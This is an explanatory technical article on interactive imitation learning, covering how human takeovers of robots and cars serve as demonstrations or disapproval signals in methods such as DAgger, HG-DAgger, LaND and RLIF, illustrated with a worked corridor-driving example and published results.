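# Human interventions as demonstrations and judgments in interactive imitation learning

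## How a person supervises a learning machine by taking over

Imitation learning methods train a machine to perform a task from examples of an expert performing it. They suit tasks that a skilled person can demonstrate but not easily program. One of the earliest successes was ALVINN, a 1980s project at Carnegie Mellon University in which a neural network learned to turn camera images into driving commands. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018) recount in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* that the network steered a vehicle across North America, although it had only a single hidden layer of five units.

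In the simplest form of imitation learning, the expert's work ends before the machine begins to act. In interactive imitation learning, the expert (the overseer) watches the machine (the learner) perform the task, takes control when it does badly, and then hands control back. The learner then trains on the record of that shared session.

### States, actions, policies and values

As an example, suppose a small car is learning to drive down a corridor. Its state is whatever matters about its situation at one moment, which here means its distance to each wall, its direction, and its speed. An action is what it does next, such as setting a steering angle. At each time step, the car observes its state, acts, and arrives in a new state. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state, or a probability for every action in that state, written π(a | s). One run from start to finish is an episode.

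Reinforcement learning, the neighbouring branch of machine learning, adds a reward, a number given after each action to show how desirable the result was. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) defines the value of a state under a policy as the expected sum of all later rewards, where each reward is multiplied by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every further step of delay. The value of an action in a state, usually written Q(s, a), is the same sum when the learner takes that action first and then follows its policy.

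Suppose the car receives a reward of 1 for every step on which it touches no wall, the episode ends at the first contact, and γ is 0.9. The car is pointed at a wall with three steps left before it hits, and its policy is to hold the wheel still. Going straight has a value of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. If a single turn of the wheel would line the car up with the corridor for good, that turn has a value of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The immediate reward is 1 in both cases, so only the value distinguishes the good action from the bad one.

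Interactive imitation learning doesn't require anyone to specify a reward, and often nobody does, because a formula for something like good driving is hard to get right. The overseer's behaviour has to supply the information instead. Some methods still learn a Q-like function from that behaviour. A few of them use cost instead of reward, so lower values are better.

### Why copying a fixed set of demonstrations fails

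Behavioural cloning is the simplest way to learn from an expert. The expert drives the car down the corridor many times while a computer stores each state and the action the expert took in it. A training program then adjusts the policy until its actions match the stored ones. For steering, the usual measure of mismatch is the squared difference between the policy's angle and the expert's, averaged over the whole record.

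This works as long as the car meets states like those in the record, but its own steering errors take it into other states. A good driver keeps to the middle, so the record holds thousands of states a metre from the wall and almost none at twenty centimetres. The copied policy is never perfect, and its small errors bring the car somewhat nearer to the wall than the expert usually was. The record has fewer examples there, so the next error is likely to be larger. Researchers call this mismatch between the states in the training data and the states the learner meets distribution shift, or covariate shift.

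In *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments*, Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues (2012) trained a controller to fly a small drone through a forest by copying a human pilot. The pilot avoided trees early, so most of the examples showed straight flight with trees off to the side. The controller's mistakes took the drone closer to trees, and more directly at them, than the pilot had ever flown. The drone then had to turn sharply to avoid a crash, but the training data contained no examples of such turns.

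The time a copied policy spends in error depends heavily on whether it can recover. Suppose the policy has a 1% chance of error at each step of a 60-step episode. If the car recovers at once from every error, it spends an average of 0.6 steps per episode in error. If it never recovers, because its first error takes it to a part of the corridor for which it has no examples, the average is about 15 steps. More demonstrations of good driving lower the 1% error rate but do little for recovery, since a good driver seldom gets into trouble. The learner still lacks expert data on the states it reaches by itself.

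### Labelling the learner's states, or taking over

There are two ways to get such data. The first leaves the learner in control: the car drives, and an expert labels each state it visits with the right action. The training program uses these labels, but the car carries out the labeled actions only some of the time, or never. DAgger, an algorithm on which much later work builds, works this way. The second way is to let the expert take over the driving.

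People are rather bad at labelling, although it seems more efficient than taking over because it yields an expert action for every state the learner visits. Ross and colleagues had their pilot hold a joystick while the drone flew itself. Choosing left or right was easy, but the stick had no effect on the aircraft, so the pilot found it hard to judge the size of the turn and tended to turn too much. The pilot was also late, having to respond to what the drone had just done. To help, the team drew a line on the video showing roughly where the current command would have sent the drone, and replayed the footage at a third of its speed so that the pilot could label it afterwards. With these aids, the drone avoided more than 680 trees over more than 3 km of flight.

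When control switches between the person and the learner at random steps, as the original DAgger allows, the car responds to the person only some of the time, which feels to them like lag in the steering. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, compare this to a known problem in aviation, where pilots who sense that an automatic system has reduced their authority tend to respond too strongly, so that human and system work against each other. In their own driving experiment, DAgger became unstable in the later rounds of training, when the learner was in control more of the time. They hypothesize that worse labels were the cause.

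Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016) measured the difficulty in a pilot study with ten students, reported in *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*. Each student taught a robot arm to push one object clear of a cluster. In one condition, the student drove the arm by remote control for all 60 runs. In the other, the student drove it for 20 runs, then used a mouse to label 40 of the robot's own runs on video at half speed. Policies trained with the labels succeeded about 40% of the time, compared with 60% for those trained on remote control alone. Afterwards, five of the students tried to reproduce the controls they had used when driving, this time in the labelling interface. Their labels had a correlation with the original controls of 0.60 for rotation and only 0.22 for extension of the arm.

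The study is small, and poor labels are not the only possible explanation, because the labelled runs also took the arm into awkward positions where the right move was harder to learn. It is evidence that labels from a person who isn't controlling the robot are unreliable. It doesn't show how good corrections by takeover are, because no one in it took over from a robot mid-run.

Taking over lets the person feel again how the machine responds to their actions. In the system of Kelly and colleagues, the expert regained control of a test car by turning the steering wheel and gave it back by pressing a button. In between, the expert alone controlled the car and saw the effect of every movement. However, this method yields expert actions only for the stretches in which the expert chose to drive. It also requires an overseer who can spot danger and react in time, and Kelly and colleagues rule it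 out for domains where people cannot.

### Who decides, and what the overseer can do

An intervention is any act by which the overseer stops or replaces the learner's action, and a takeover is only one kind. The forest pilot could take over the drone or force an emergency landing. In *HiL-ResRL* (2026), a method for refining robot policies, the operator can similarly guide the arm through a difficult phase or, when the robot is in a dangerous state or a deadlock that guidance cannot fix, trigger a reset that records an immediate failure. After a takeover, the record contains the overseer's corrective actions. An emergency stop leaves no such actions, so the record shows that the learner's behaviour was bad enough to end but not what the learner should have done.

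It matters just as much who decides when control changes hands. Control is human-gated if the overseer decides, as in the examples so far, and robot-gated if the machine does. *AutoIntervene* (2026) describes a current robot-gated system that scores the camera images and the learner's proposed actions. The system passes control to an operator when the scores fail a calibrated test and takes it back once the proposals have regained enough support. In *Expert Intervention Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) object to robot gating in continuous control, arguing that people are sensitive to timing and find sporadic demands for action more burdensome than an unbroken stretch of driving.

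A human-gated takeover shows that a person judged the situation bad enough to act, and the person's decision not to take over can also reflect a judgment of the learner. Robot gating provides neither judgment, because the takeover happens when a score crosses a threshold. The person's actions during the takeover may be equally good to copy in both cases.

### An episode of sixty steps

In this invented episode, a car travels along a corridor two metres wide. Control is human-gated, and the overseer watches throughout. The learner drives steps 1 to 40. It keeps to the middle, a metre from either wall, until about step 25, then drifts right and is twenty centimetres from the wall at step 40. The overseer drives steps 41 to 50 and brings the car back to the middle. The learner drives steps 51 to 60, and the episode ends without another takeover.

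| Steps | In control | Part of the episode |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to somewhere before 40 | learner | early steps left alone |
| the last few up to 40 | learner | steps just before the takeover |
| 41 to 50 | overseer | the correction |
| 51 to 60 | learner | steps after control is returned |

For each step, the log records the state, the action the car carried out, and who chose it. It doesn't record rewards, reasons, or the boundary between the first two rows of the table, so anyone who wants to use that distinction has to draw the boundary themselves. The drift began around step 25. The overseer may have noticed it at step 30 and waited to see whether the car would correct itself, or noticed it at step 38 and needed the remaining time to react.

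The correction gives the learner ten expert actions in states that it reached by its own mistakes, which is the data that behavioural cloning lacked. These actions show how to get away from the wall, but they start from a place where the overseer never wanted the car to be. Spencer and colleagues illustrate this with a rally car that skids towards the edge of a track. A good learner should learn how to recover, and also that the middle of the track is a better place to drive than the edge. The second lesson comes from the fact that the overseer intervened, not from any single action in the correction. The actions may also vary in quality, and *ROVE* (2026), a method for humanoid robots, treats intervention data as a mixture of good and bad from the start.

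The overseer did nothing at fifty of the steps. Spencer and colleagues take such inaction as a sign that the learner's behaviour was good enough, though not necessarily right, since the overseer may have let pass actions they would not have chosen themselves. This reading seems safe for steps 1 to 20 but doubtful for step 35, when the car was well into its drift. It also depends on the overseer stepping in whenever the learner needs it. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Physical AI*, note that fewer interventions may lower costs but that withholding necessary help undermines safety. A log of interventions alone does not show whether the learner was competent or the overseer was negligent.

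How to interpret a log of takeovers can depend on what the overseer could see of the learner's plans. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a headset that shows the operator the robot arm's next 30 planned actions, or 1.5 seconds of motion, overlaid on the real workspace. The operator holds a trigger to take over and releases it to hand back control. An operator who sees this preview can step in before anything has gone wrong. The takeover at step 41 would then be evidence against what the learner was about to do, while the steps before it might have been fine. Handing back control is also informative, because the learner keeps producing plans while the operator drives. Jiang and colleagues count the plans displayed during the takeover as rejected, except for the last one before release, which they count as accepted.

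Work on real robots also shows that most of a log can depend on how the operator's inaction is interpreted. In *Training in Deployment*, Gu, Wei and colleagues (2026) let a two-armed robot practise while an operator stood by to take over, and recorded whether each action came from the human or the policy. For one task, putting a screwdriver bit into a holder, they collected 38,839 frames, of which the operator controlled 1,432, or 3.69%. A method that keeps only corrections would discard the other 96%. In the corridor example, the overseer controls a larger share, ten steps in sixty, or about 17%.

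Gu and colleagues compared ways of training a policy on new data that contained both human and learner actions. Training on all of the data, labeled by source, produced a policy that completed 80.0% of the task's milestones on average. Training on only the human actions gave 67.5%, and training on all of the data without source labels gave 65.0%. These figures come from one task with 20 trials per variant, so the difference between 67.5% and 65.0% means little. The team also kept only successful episodes, in which the learner's actions are more likely to be good than its actions in general. The result therefore supports training on the steps where the overseer did not intervene, but it does not establish that each of those steps was acceptable.

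Researchers have given four answers to the question of which of the sixty steps are demonstration, which are judgment, and what the overseer's inaction meant. If interventions are demonstrations, the learner should copy steps 41 to 50 and ignore the rest. If they express disapproval, the takeover counts against whatever led up to it, and the learner should drive so that the overseer has no reason to step in. If they are both, the learner should copy the correction and also sort its own steps into acceptable and unacceptable ones. If the whole episode is evidence about the overseer, the learner should infer what wishes and what expectations about the car would lead a person to let it drift for fifteen steps and then take the wheel at step 41.

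## Interventions as demonstrations to copy

The simplest way to use the corridor log is to treat steps 41 to 50 as more expert driving, add them to the learner's existing demonstrations, and retrain the policy in the same way. *Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026) takes this approach with a model for robots that handle objects on a desktop. It keeps the same loss function when moving from demonstrations to corrections and gives every sample from either source the same weight.

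Copying interventions is simple and needs no reward. Training is stable because each example pairs a state with an action that a person took, and that action stays fixed while the policy changes. A method that learns values trains partly on its own estimates of future reward, and errors in those estimates carry over into the policy. Copying also keeps the policy close to what the person did. The policy may still behave strangely in states unlike any in the data, but without a reward, it can't learn to exploit one in ways its designers didn't intend.

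*EXPO-FT* (2026) proposes a reinforcement learning alternative to human-gated copying, but describes copying as a natural choice for improving vision-language-action models, the large pretrained networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Copying is simple and works on these models directly. However, according to the paper, it optimizes no reward and cannot use the learner's own imperfect attempts. A learner that only copies therefore cannot learn that another action is better than the person's.

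### DAgger

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which works in rounds. Round i goes as follows:

1. The car drives for T steps under a mixture of two drivers. At each step it carries out the expert's action with probability βᵢ, and the learner's action otherwise.
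2. The expert supplies the right action for every state the car visited, including those in which the learner was driving.
3. These pairs of states and actions join the pairs from all earlier rounds.
4. A training program fits a new policy to the whole collection, and this policy drives in the next round.

At the end, the designer keeps whichever policy did best in validation.

In the first round, the expert usually controls every step (β = 1), which makes it ordinary behavioural cloning. After that, β can halve each round, leaving the expert in control of 50% of the steps in round two and 25% in round three, or it can drop straight to 0. Expert control is mixed in because early policies make many mistakes and may spend their time in states that later policies never visit.

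Ross and colleagues tested these choices on the video game Super Mario Bros., with a planning program as the expert. Controllers that had only cloned the planner often got stuck against obstacles, because the planner always jumped well before it reached an obstacle and its demonstrations never showed how to get free. DAgger's later rounds supplied those examples. On stages about 4,250 long, its controllers covered an average distance of 3,030 when β halved and only slightly less, 2,980, when β dropped to 0 at once. Ross and colleagues suggest that the immediate drop may have filled the early data with states in which Mario was stuck.

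In another game, a human expert steered a kart around a track floating in space. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 examples. More laps of demonstration did not improve the controller trained by behavioral cloning, because the laps were nearly all alike. After five rounds of DAgger, the kart almost never fell off the track, and after fifteen it never did.

*Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025), a survey, notes that DAgger's expert has usually been another algorithm, because the expert has to label so many states.

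### How errors grow with the length of the task

Ross and colleagues also bounded how much worse than the expert a copied policy can be. Let J(π) be the expected total cost of running policy π for T steps, where each step has a cost between 0 and 1, and let π* be the expert's policy. Let ε be the probability that the learner's action differs from the expert's.

If ε is the error rate in states that the expert visits, as in behavioural cloning, then

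J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε.

At each of T steps the learner has a chance ε of making an error, and an error can affect up to T steps. For T = 50 and ε = 0.001, the added term, T²ε, is 2,500 × 0.001 = 2.5. A learner that gets completely lost after its first error would spend about 1.25 of the 50 steps in error on average, about half the added term. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) uses this case to explain the quadratic growth.

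If ε is instead the error rate in states that the learner itself visits, then

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε.

If the learner takes one wrong action and the expert drives from then on, u is the most that action can add to the total cost, whatever the action is and wherever the learner takes it. The bound follows from replacing the expert with the learner one step at a time. At first the expert drives all 50 steps, then the learner drives the first step, then the first two, and so on. Each of the T replacements changes one action with probability ε, and a changed action adds at most u to the total cost. With u = 1, the added term is 50 × 0.001 = 0.05, one fiftieth of the cloning term.

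In the corridor, u = 1 would mean that a wrong turn adds no more error than one fully bad step if a good driver takes over immediately. If a wrong turn can wedge the car against the wall for the rest of the run, u can be as large as 50, and the added term is 2.5 again. A better algorithm wouldn't help in such a task. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can beat quadratic growth in the worst case, even if the learner can query the expert while learning. Later work proved that DAgger does better when the expert can recover from mistakes with limited added error, as *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023) recounts. *Multi-Turn Code Generation Through Single-Step Rewards* (2025) extends DAgger's guarantee to programs written in several attempts, but the guarantee still requires that the expert can recover in one step.

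The figures 2.5 and 0.05 are also hard to compare directly, because the two error rates refer to different states, and distribution shift can make the second rate much larger than the first. The second bound is useful only if training makes the error rate small in the learner's own states. Ross and colleagues showed that DAgger does this by analyzing its training rounds as a repeated game.

In each round of the game, the learner proposes a policy and incurs a loss equal to that policy's error in the states that this round's driving produced. The learner's regret is its average loss over all rounds minus that of the best single policy chosen afterwards. Retraining on all the data so far means playing the policy that would have done best in the rounds up to then. If the losses are strongly convex, meaning they curve upwards like a bowl around a single minimum, the regret of this strategy shrinks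 towards zero. The average error of the policies, each measured in the states it produced, therefore approaches ε_N, the error of the best fixed policy over N rounds. At least one policy in the sequence must do as well as the average, so DAgger has found a policy to which the second bound applies.

The full result is J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε_N + O(1), after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT. The O(1) term doesn't grow with T, but it means 0.05 is only one part of the bound. The result depends on three conditions. The loss must be strongly convex, which held for the simple controllers in the two games but does not hold for today's neural networks. Some policy of the chosen kind must match the expert in all the collected states, or ε_N will not be small. The expert must also label every state in the learner's runs, which an overseer who takes over only occasionally does not do.

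Researchers dispute how much the horizon T matters. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) re-examines the cloning bound and suggests that the benefits of online methods such as DAgger may have other sources. *Learning Equilibria from Data* (2025) summarizes the 2024 paper's main result: if the expert's policy is deterministic and the same at every step, and rewards are sparse, the number of demonstrations that cloning needs does not grow with T. This weakens the argument for online methods based on improving the bound from T² to T, but it does not undermine the kart experiment, in which more demonstrations brought no improvement but labels for the states the learner itself reached did.

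### HG-DAgger

Kelly and colleagues replaced DAgger's random mixing with a human overseer who decides when to take control. Their method assumes that the overseer has in mind a set of safe states and drives whenever the car is outside it. The dataset starts with ordinary demonstrations. After that, the computer stores pairs of states and actions only while the overseer is driving. It adds them to the earlier data and trains the next policy at the end of each round.

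HG-DAgger keeps the ten pairs from steps 41 to 50 of the sixty-step corridor log and discards the fifty learner steps. DAgger would have required expert labels for all sixty steps. Steps 25 to 40 need to be discarded, since a learner that copied them would learn to drift. *RePO-VLA* (2026) similarly argues that the part of a robot arm's run that leads into a failure should not count as expert data. HG-DAgger also discards steps 1 to 20, which were probably fine, because it has no rule for distinguishing them from steps 25 to 40.

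The method uses the timing of takeovers only to estimate which states are risky. Its learner is an ensemble of neural networks that each output an action. Kelly and colleagues call the spread of these outputs the learner's doubt, which should be high in states that are rare in the data. They record the doubt at every takeover and, after training, set a threshold τ equal to the mean of the last quarter of these values. After 40 takeovers, τ would be the mean of the last ten, which come from policies most like the finished one. States with doubt above τ count as risky. The overseer's decision to step in serves here as a judgment, but it doesn't change the policy.

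Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a driving task in which a car had to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane road. The stationary cars were about 30 metres apart, in randomly chosen lanes. The researchers first trained a policy by cloning 10,000 expert actions, then refined it separately with more cloning, with DAgger, and with HG-DAgger, using five rounds of 2,000 further labels each. The last HG-DAgger round had fewer than 2,000 because the learner was by then avoiding unsafe situations by itself. In simulation, with all methods tested on the same eight obstacle layouts, HG-DAgger reduced collisions and road departures faster and more steadily than the other two.

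In simulation, the doubt threshold τ also separated safer starting states from riskier ones. The trained policy had about 0.6 collisions and 0.6 road departures per kilometre when it started from states with doubt below τ, compared with about 7.5 collisions and 12.1 departures when it started from states above τ. Kelly and colleagues restricted both groups to moderate positions, headings and speeds, so the difference doesn't come from starting one group in hopeless situations.

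They then trained and tested the methods on a real car that drove among simulated obstacles, with a safety driver on board.

| Method | Collisions | Road departures | Distance from human steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 1 | 6 | 0.1173 |
| DAgger | 1 | 1 | 0.1057 |
| HG-DAgger | 0 | 0 | 0.0834 |

The last column compares the distribution of steering angles with that of human driving, and lower values mean a closer match. The rates that Kelly and colleagues report imply only about a kilometre of test driving for cloning and for DAgger. One collision against none over such a distance is very little evidence, and they present the result mainly as a reason for further tests on real vehicles.

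### Learning to recover without learning to avoid trouble

The main objection to HG-DAgger is that a learner trained on recoveries may learn to recover without learning to stay out of trouble. Spencer and colleagues make this precise in their Corollary 2, which applies the no-regret argument to a learner that trains only on the overseer's actions during takeovers. The argument still holds, but it guarantees only that some policy in the sequence is close to the best possible at imitating the overseer in states where the overseer has taken over. The corollary has no term for the states in which the learner drives, so a policy can satisfy it and still need rescuing in every episode.

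Spencer and colleagues show how this can happen with an example in their appendix. The learner chooses left or right at the start, and going left leads to a second state where it must choose again. The overseer considers this state unacceptable, takes over whenever the learner reaches it, and goes left. They score each of the four possible policies by its unacceptable steps and its mismatches with the overseer's recovery.

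| Choice at the start | Choice in the second state | Unacceptable steps | Mismatched recovery actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | left | 2 | 0 |
| left | right | 2 | 1 |
| right | left | 0 | 0 |
| right | right | 0 | 0 |

A learner that trains only on recoveries uses only the last column, where three policies tie at zero. One of these policies gets into trouble every time and then copies the recovery perfectly. More rounds of training do not break the tie, because each takeover adds another copy of the same pair and no data about the start.

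### What demonstrations and repeated rounds supply

The example leaves out the demonstrations that HG-DAgger starts with. If the data included even one full run in which the expert went right at the start, the two policies that go left would each make an error there, which would break the tie in favour of avoiding trouble. In Kelly and colleagues' experiment, the first 10,000 labels came from complete expert driving, so corrections never made up more than half of the data. The corrections show how to get the car back to where it should be, as shown in the demonstrations.

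Repeated rounds help in tasks where the actions that recover from an error resemble those that avoid it. A car that has learned to steer away at twenty centimetres from the wall may also begin to steer away at thirty, since a trained network tends to produce similar actions in similar states, and the overseer then has less reason to step in. In *Recova* (2026), people took over from a robot learning to draw a mahjong tile in seven of eight episodes in the first round of DAgger and in none of seven in the fourth. The share of episodes that the learned policy completed rose from 12.5% to 85.7%. Across the tasks in that study, training on the collected data raised average success from 23.8% to 77.5%. The data also contained full human demonstrations, so recoveries alone might not have produced this gain.

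This reply works only if there are enough demonstrations in the right places. Spencer and colleagues gave every method one full demonstration before training a small car to take a sharp corner. The HG-DAgger car learned to avoid collisions after 223 expert samples, fewer than their own method needed, but it weaved. Its steering was almost twice as jerky as the human driver's (0.0217 against 0.0114 on their measure). They attribute this to the data, which consisted largely of abrupt recovery movements. Although the HG-DAgger car copied this abruptness, it stayed slightly further from obstacles than the car trained with their method, at an average of 0.437 metres against 0.396.

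Jiang and colleagues found a similar effect with more demonstrations. They trained robot-arm policies on between three and thirty demonstrations plus five episodes of corrections. In some episodes the operator reacted to what the robot was doing, and in others the operator used the headset preview to step in before an expected error. In ten successful runs per condition, they counted unnecessary recoveries, which are movements that look like a recovery when nothing has gone wrong. Policies trained on the reactive corrections made about ten times as many as policies trained on the early ones.

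These recoveries did not consistently lower the robot's success rate. When the robot was trained by copying the smallest number of demonstrations, reactive corrections gave success rates of 56%, 48%, 24% and 20% on the four tasks, and early corrections gave 56%, 40%, 28% and 36%. A mixture of the two did better than either on every task, at 60%, 52%, 36% and 60%. Each figure comes from only 25 trials, but the pattern suggests that a copying learner benefits from seeing both how to escape an error and how to act before one. Jiang and colleagues collected all corrections in a single round with a fixed policy, so their experiment cannot show whether further rounds would have removed the extra recoveries.

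Further rounds do not directly fill one gap in the data. At step 30 of the corridor episode, the car is a little right of the middle and still heading towards the wall. The overseer's correction passes through the same positions on the way back, but with the car pointing the other way, so the log contains no expert action for the beginning of a drift. The original demonstrations may not contain one either, and the learner drifted in spite of them. If the overseer waits until twenty centimetres in every round, the learner may settle into drifting out and steering back. An overseer who tolerates this pattern will stop intervening, and HG-DAgger will then receive no more data to correct it.

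### Copying corrections in 2025 and 2026

The first DAgger policies played games, and the first HG-DAgger policy took seven numbers describing the road as input. Developers now use the same procedure to finish training large pretrained robot models. *DeMaVLA* (2026), for example, describes a clothes-folding model trained with a human gate based on HG-DAgger's.

*SOP* (2026) describes a larger system from the robot maker AgiBot, in which ten two-armed robots practised at the same time and sent their data to one shared policy. Three hours of training with HG-DAgger brought success rates to 94% for restocking groceries, 96% for folding laundry and 98% for assembling boxes. As with the kart laps, corrections helped more than extra demonstrations. In a separate test of a partly pretrained model, 80 more hours of human demonstrations raised success from 57.6% to 61.2%, while three hours of practice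 with corrections raised it from 57.1% to 80.0%.

The same system also ran with a reinforcement learning method that learns a value function. HG-DAgger did better, most clearly on the groceries, which the developers think is because accurate values are hard to learn across so many different objects. This supports using stable supervised training. However, their version of HG-DAgger also learned from the robots' unassisted runs and older demonstrations, so the corrections don't fully account for its results.

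Other recent work changes what a correction contains. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) reports that human-gated collection tends to do well in practice, even though a long stretch of expert control may carry the robot far from any state the learner would reach alone. In *Compliant Residual DAgger*, Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025) avoid such stretches by letting a person push the robot gently while its policy keeps running. The training program then learns these small adjustments as an addition to the policy's actions. In *RaC* (2025), operators follow a protocol in which every intervention first returns the robot to a familiar state and then makes progress on the task. Without a protocol, the data tended to overemphasize either recovery or progress.

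The benefit of corrections also depends on how good the policy already is. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), which describes an entry in a simulated robotics competition, reports that human corrections improved single tasks at small scale. It concludes that corrections were probably most useful for undertrained models, since further training of the main policy closed most of the gap without them. *Learning to Fold* (2026), by a prizewinner in a garment-folding contest, describes using DAgger on a real robot because the organizers' demonstrations showed only clean, successful folds. He concentrated on the hardest starting positions, but the final round was easier than he expected. He suspects he would have scored higher if he had spent the effort on clean folds from easy starts.

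## Interventions as disapproval to avoid

Copying makes the learner depend on how well the overseer drove during steps 41 to 50. The learner can instead treat the takeover itself as disapproval and train to avoid takeovers, regardless of how well the overseer drove.

The main argument for this reading is that people often find it easier to notice a mistake than to correct it well. In *RLIF*, Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) give the example of a safety driver in an autonomous car who slams on the brakes just before a collision. The driver is right to intervene, but hard braking is a poor example to copy because the car could have slowed down or changed lanes much earlier.

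Corrections can also be poor because the overseer lacks skill or good controls. Someone guiding a robot arm with a 3D mouse may see that a peg will miss its hole but lack the dexterity to insert it.

Some evidence suggests that corrections are worse than ordinary demonstrations. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, had eight people supervise a simulated robot arm, and used a well-trained reference policy to estimate how much each human action delayed the task. On average, the task would take 3.16 times as long after an intervention action as after the best action, compared with 1.91 times for human demonstrations. Poor corrections can harm a learner that copies them. In one of the robot experiments in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025), the success rate of HG-DAgger fell to 40% as more poor interventions entered its data, while a method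 that balanced copying with reinforcement learning stayed at 100%.

These results don't show that the same people were any better at deciding when to intervene, which is the other half of the argument. If they were, the learner could gain from an intervention without copying the correction. Even an emergency stop would then be useful, although a person who only blocks catastrophic actions would give the learner little guidance on the rest of the task.

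### LaND

*LaND* (Kahn, Abbeel and Levine, 2020) applied this idea to a small wheeled robot that drives along sidewalks. A person followed with a remote control and disengaged the robot's autonomy when the robot hit an obstacle, drove into the street or a driveway, or was about to. The person then steered it back and switched autonomy on again. Developers of autonomous vehicles already record such disengagements, mainly to find faults, but Kahn and colleagues used them as training data.

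The neural network takes the current camera image and a sequence of possible steering commands. For each command, it outputs the probability that the person will have disengaged the robot by that point. A planner compares thousands of sequences, chooses the one with the lowest sum of probabilities, carries out only its first command, and then plans again.

In training, Kahn and colleagues labelled every step after a disengagement as disengaged too, whatever the command. As a result, the planner penalizes earlier disengagements more. If it looks ten steps ahead, a plan certain to cause a disengagement at the third step gets a penalty of 8, because steps three to ten all count, while one certain to cause it at the ninth step gets a penalty of only 2. In the corridor at step 30, the network should predict that holding the wheel still will lead to a takeover, and the planner should turn left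 without needing an example of a person doing so there.

The dataset covered 17.4 km of driving and contained 1,926 disengagements. On 2.3 km of new sidewalk, LaND drove an average of 87.5 metres before a disengagement, compared with 13.4 metres for behavioural cloning. However, the cloned policy learned from the same log, with everything within two metres of a disengagement removed. Most of the log came from autonomous policies rather than a skilled driver. The result shows that disengagements contain useful information, but it doesn't show that avoiding them works better than copying good corrections.

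The robot also improved with practice. After Kahn and colleagues added data from a further 1.3 km of sidewalk, the average distance between disengagements on that same stretch rose from 101.2 to 218.3 metres, reducing the number of disengagements from about thirteen to six.

Kahn and colleagues assume that a robot that avoids disengagements will perform its task. This is plausible for a robot that only chooses where to steer, but *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) argues that in other settings, avoiding interventions can leave the task underspecified.

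A third method in the comparison, reinforcement learning with a reward of −1 for each disengagement and 0 otherwise, covered only 2.0 metres. Kahn and colleagues had to assemble it from existing code and could not reproduce the original conditions exactly, so its failure is weak evidence about the reward itself. The result does show that labelling disengagements as bad is not enough without an algorithm that can learn from the labels.

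### How RLIF turns a takeover into a reward

Luo and colleagues use almost the same reward in RLIF, short for reinforcement learning via intervention feedback. They keep the human-gated loop of HG-DAgger but replace copying with reinforcement learning:

1. The computer can start with a small set of demonstrations, each step of which has a reward of 0.
2. The learner drives, and the overseer takes over when they see fit.
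3. The computer stores every step as a transition, which consists of a state, an action and the next state. The transition just before an intervention gets a reward of −1, and every other transition gets 0.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy on all the transitions so far, and the new policy drives in the next round.

The highest possible total reward is 0, which a policy earns if the overseer never intervenes.

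In the corridor log, step 40 gets −1 and the other 59 steps get 0. The learner trains on all 60 steps, whereas HG-DAgger would keep only 10. The penalty also affects earlier steps, because the value of an action includes later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9, the value at step 30 is −1 × 0.9¹⁰, or about −0.35, along the logged path. The table shows the same calculation for other steps and for the discount factor of 0.99 that Luo and colleagues used.

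| Step | Value along the logged path, γ = 0.9 | Value along the logged path, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.04 | −0.74 |
| 25 | −0.21 | −0.86 |
| 30 | −0.35 | −0.90 |
| 35 | −0.59 | −0.95 |
| 40 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 41 to 60 | 0 | 0 |

With γ = 0.99, step 10 receives most of the penalty, although the car was still in the middle of the corridor. More episodes can correct this. The algorithm estimates the value of step 30 as the reward at that step plus γ times the value of the next state, assuming that the *current* policy drives from there. Suppose other episodes show that a left turn at step 31 prevents the takeover. Once the policy makes that turn, the estimated value at step 31 rises to 0, and so do the values of the steps before it. The penalty then stays with the actions that still lead to a takeover.

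RLIF therefore doesn't require anyone to decide which steps before a takeover were bad. It does need enough varied driving data to identify them, because the algorithm can't determine from a single log whether the mistake happened at step 10 or step 39.

The data contain actions by the overseer and by older versions of the learner, so the algorithm must be off-policy, meaning that it can learn from actions the current policy did not choose. Luo and colleagues use RLPD, which combines earlier data with new experience, trains several value networks at once and makes many updates for each new step. The choice of algorithm made a large difference on a hopping task, where RLIF averaged 108.5 and another algorithm, IQL, averaged 26.9 with the same kind of simulated overseer.

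The overseer's steps, 41 to 50, still help the learner by showing that steering away from the wall leads to states without further takeovers. The learner doesn't have to copy them and may find a smoother way back. But nobody intervenes on the overseer, so even a clumsy correction gets the best possible reward at every step.

### A simulated overseer

To test RLIF with overseers of different skill, Luo and colleagues wrote an intervention rule that separates how well a person acts from how well they judge. The overseer has a policy of their own, π_exp, which may be poor. They judge actions with a separate value function, Q_ref, which belongs to a reference policy that may be much better. Where π is the learner's policy, the probability of an intervention is

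- β, if Q_ref(s, π_exp(s)) > Q_ref(s, π(s)) + δ
- 1 − β, otherwise.

The overseer usually intervenes when their own action would be better than the learner's by more than δ, the shortfall they tolerate. In the earlier example of the car three steps from hitting a wall, going straight was worth 2.71 and turning was worth 10, so the gap is 7.29. An overseer who would turn, with δ = 1 and β = 0.95, intervenes with probability 0.95. If the gap were 0.5, the probability would be 0.05. This 5% error rate makes the signal noisy, but bad actions still receive far more penalties than acceptable ones.

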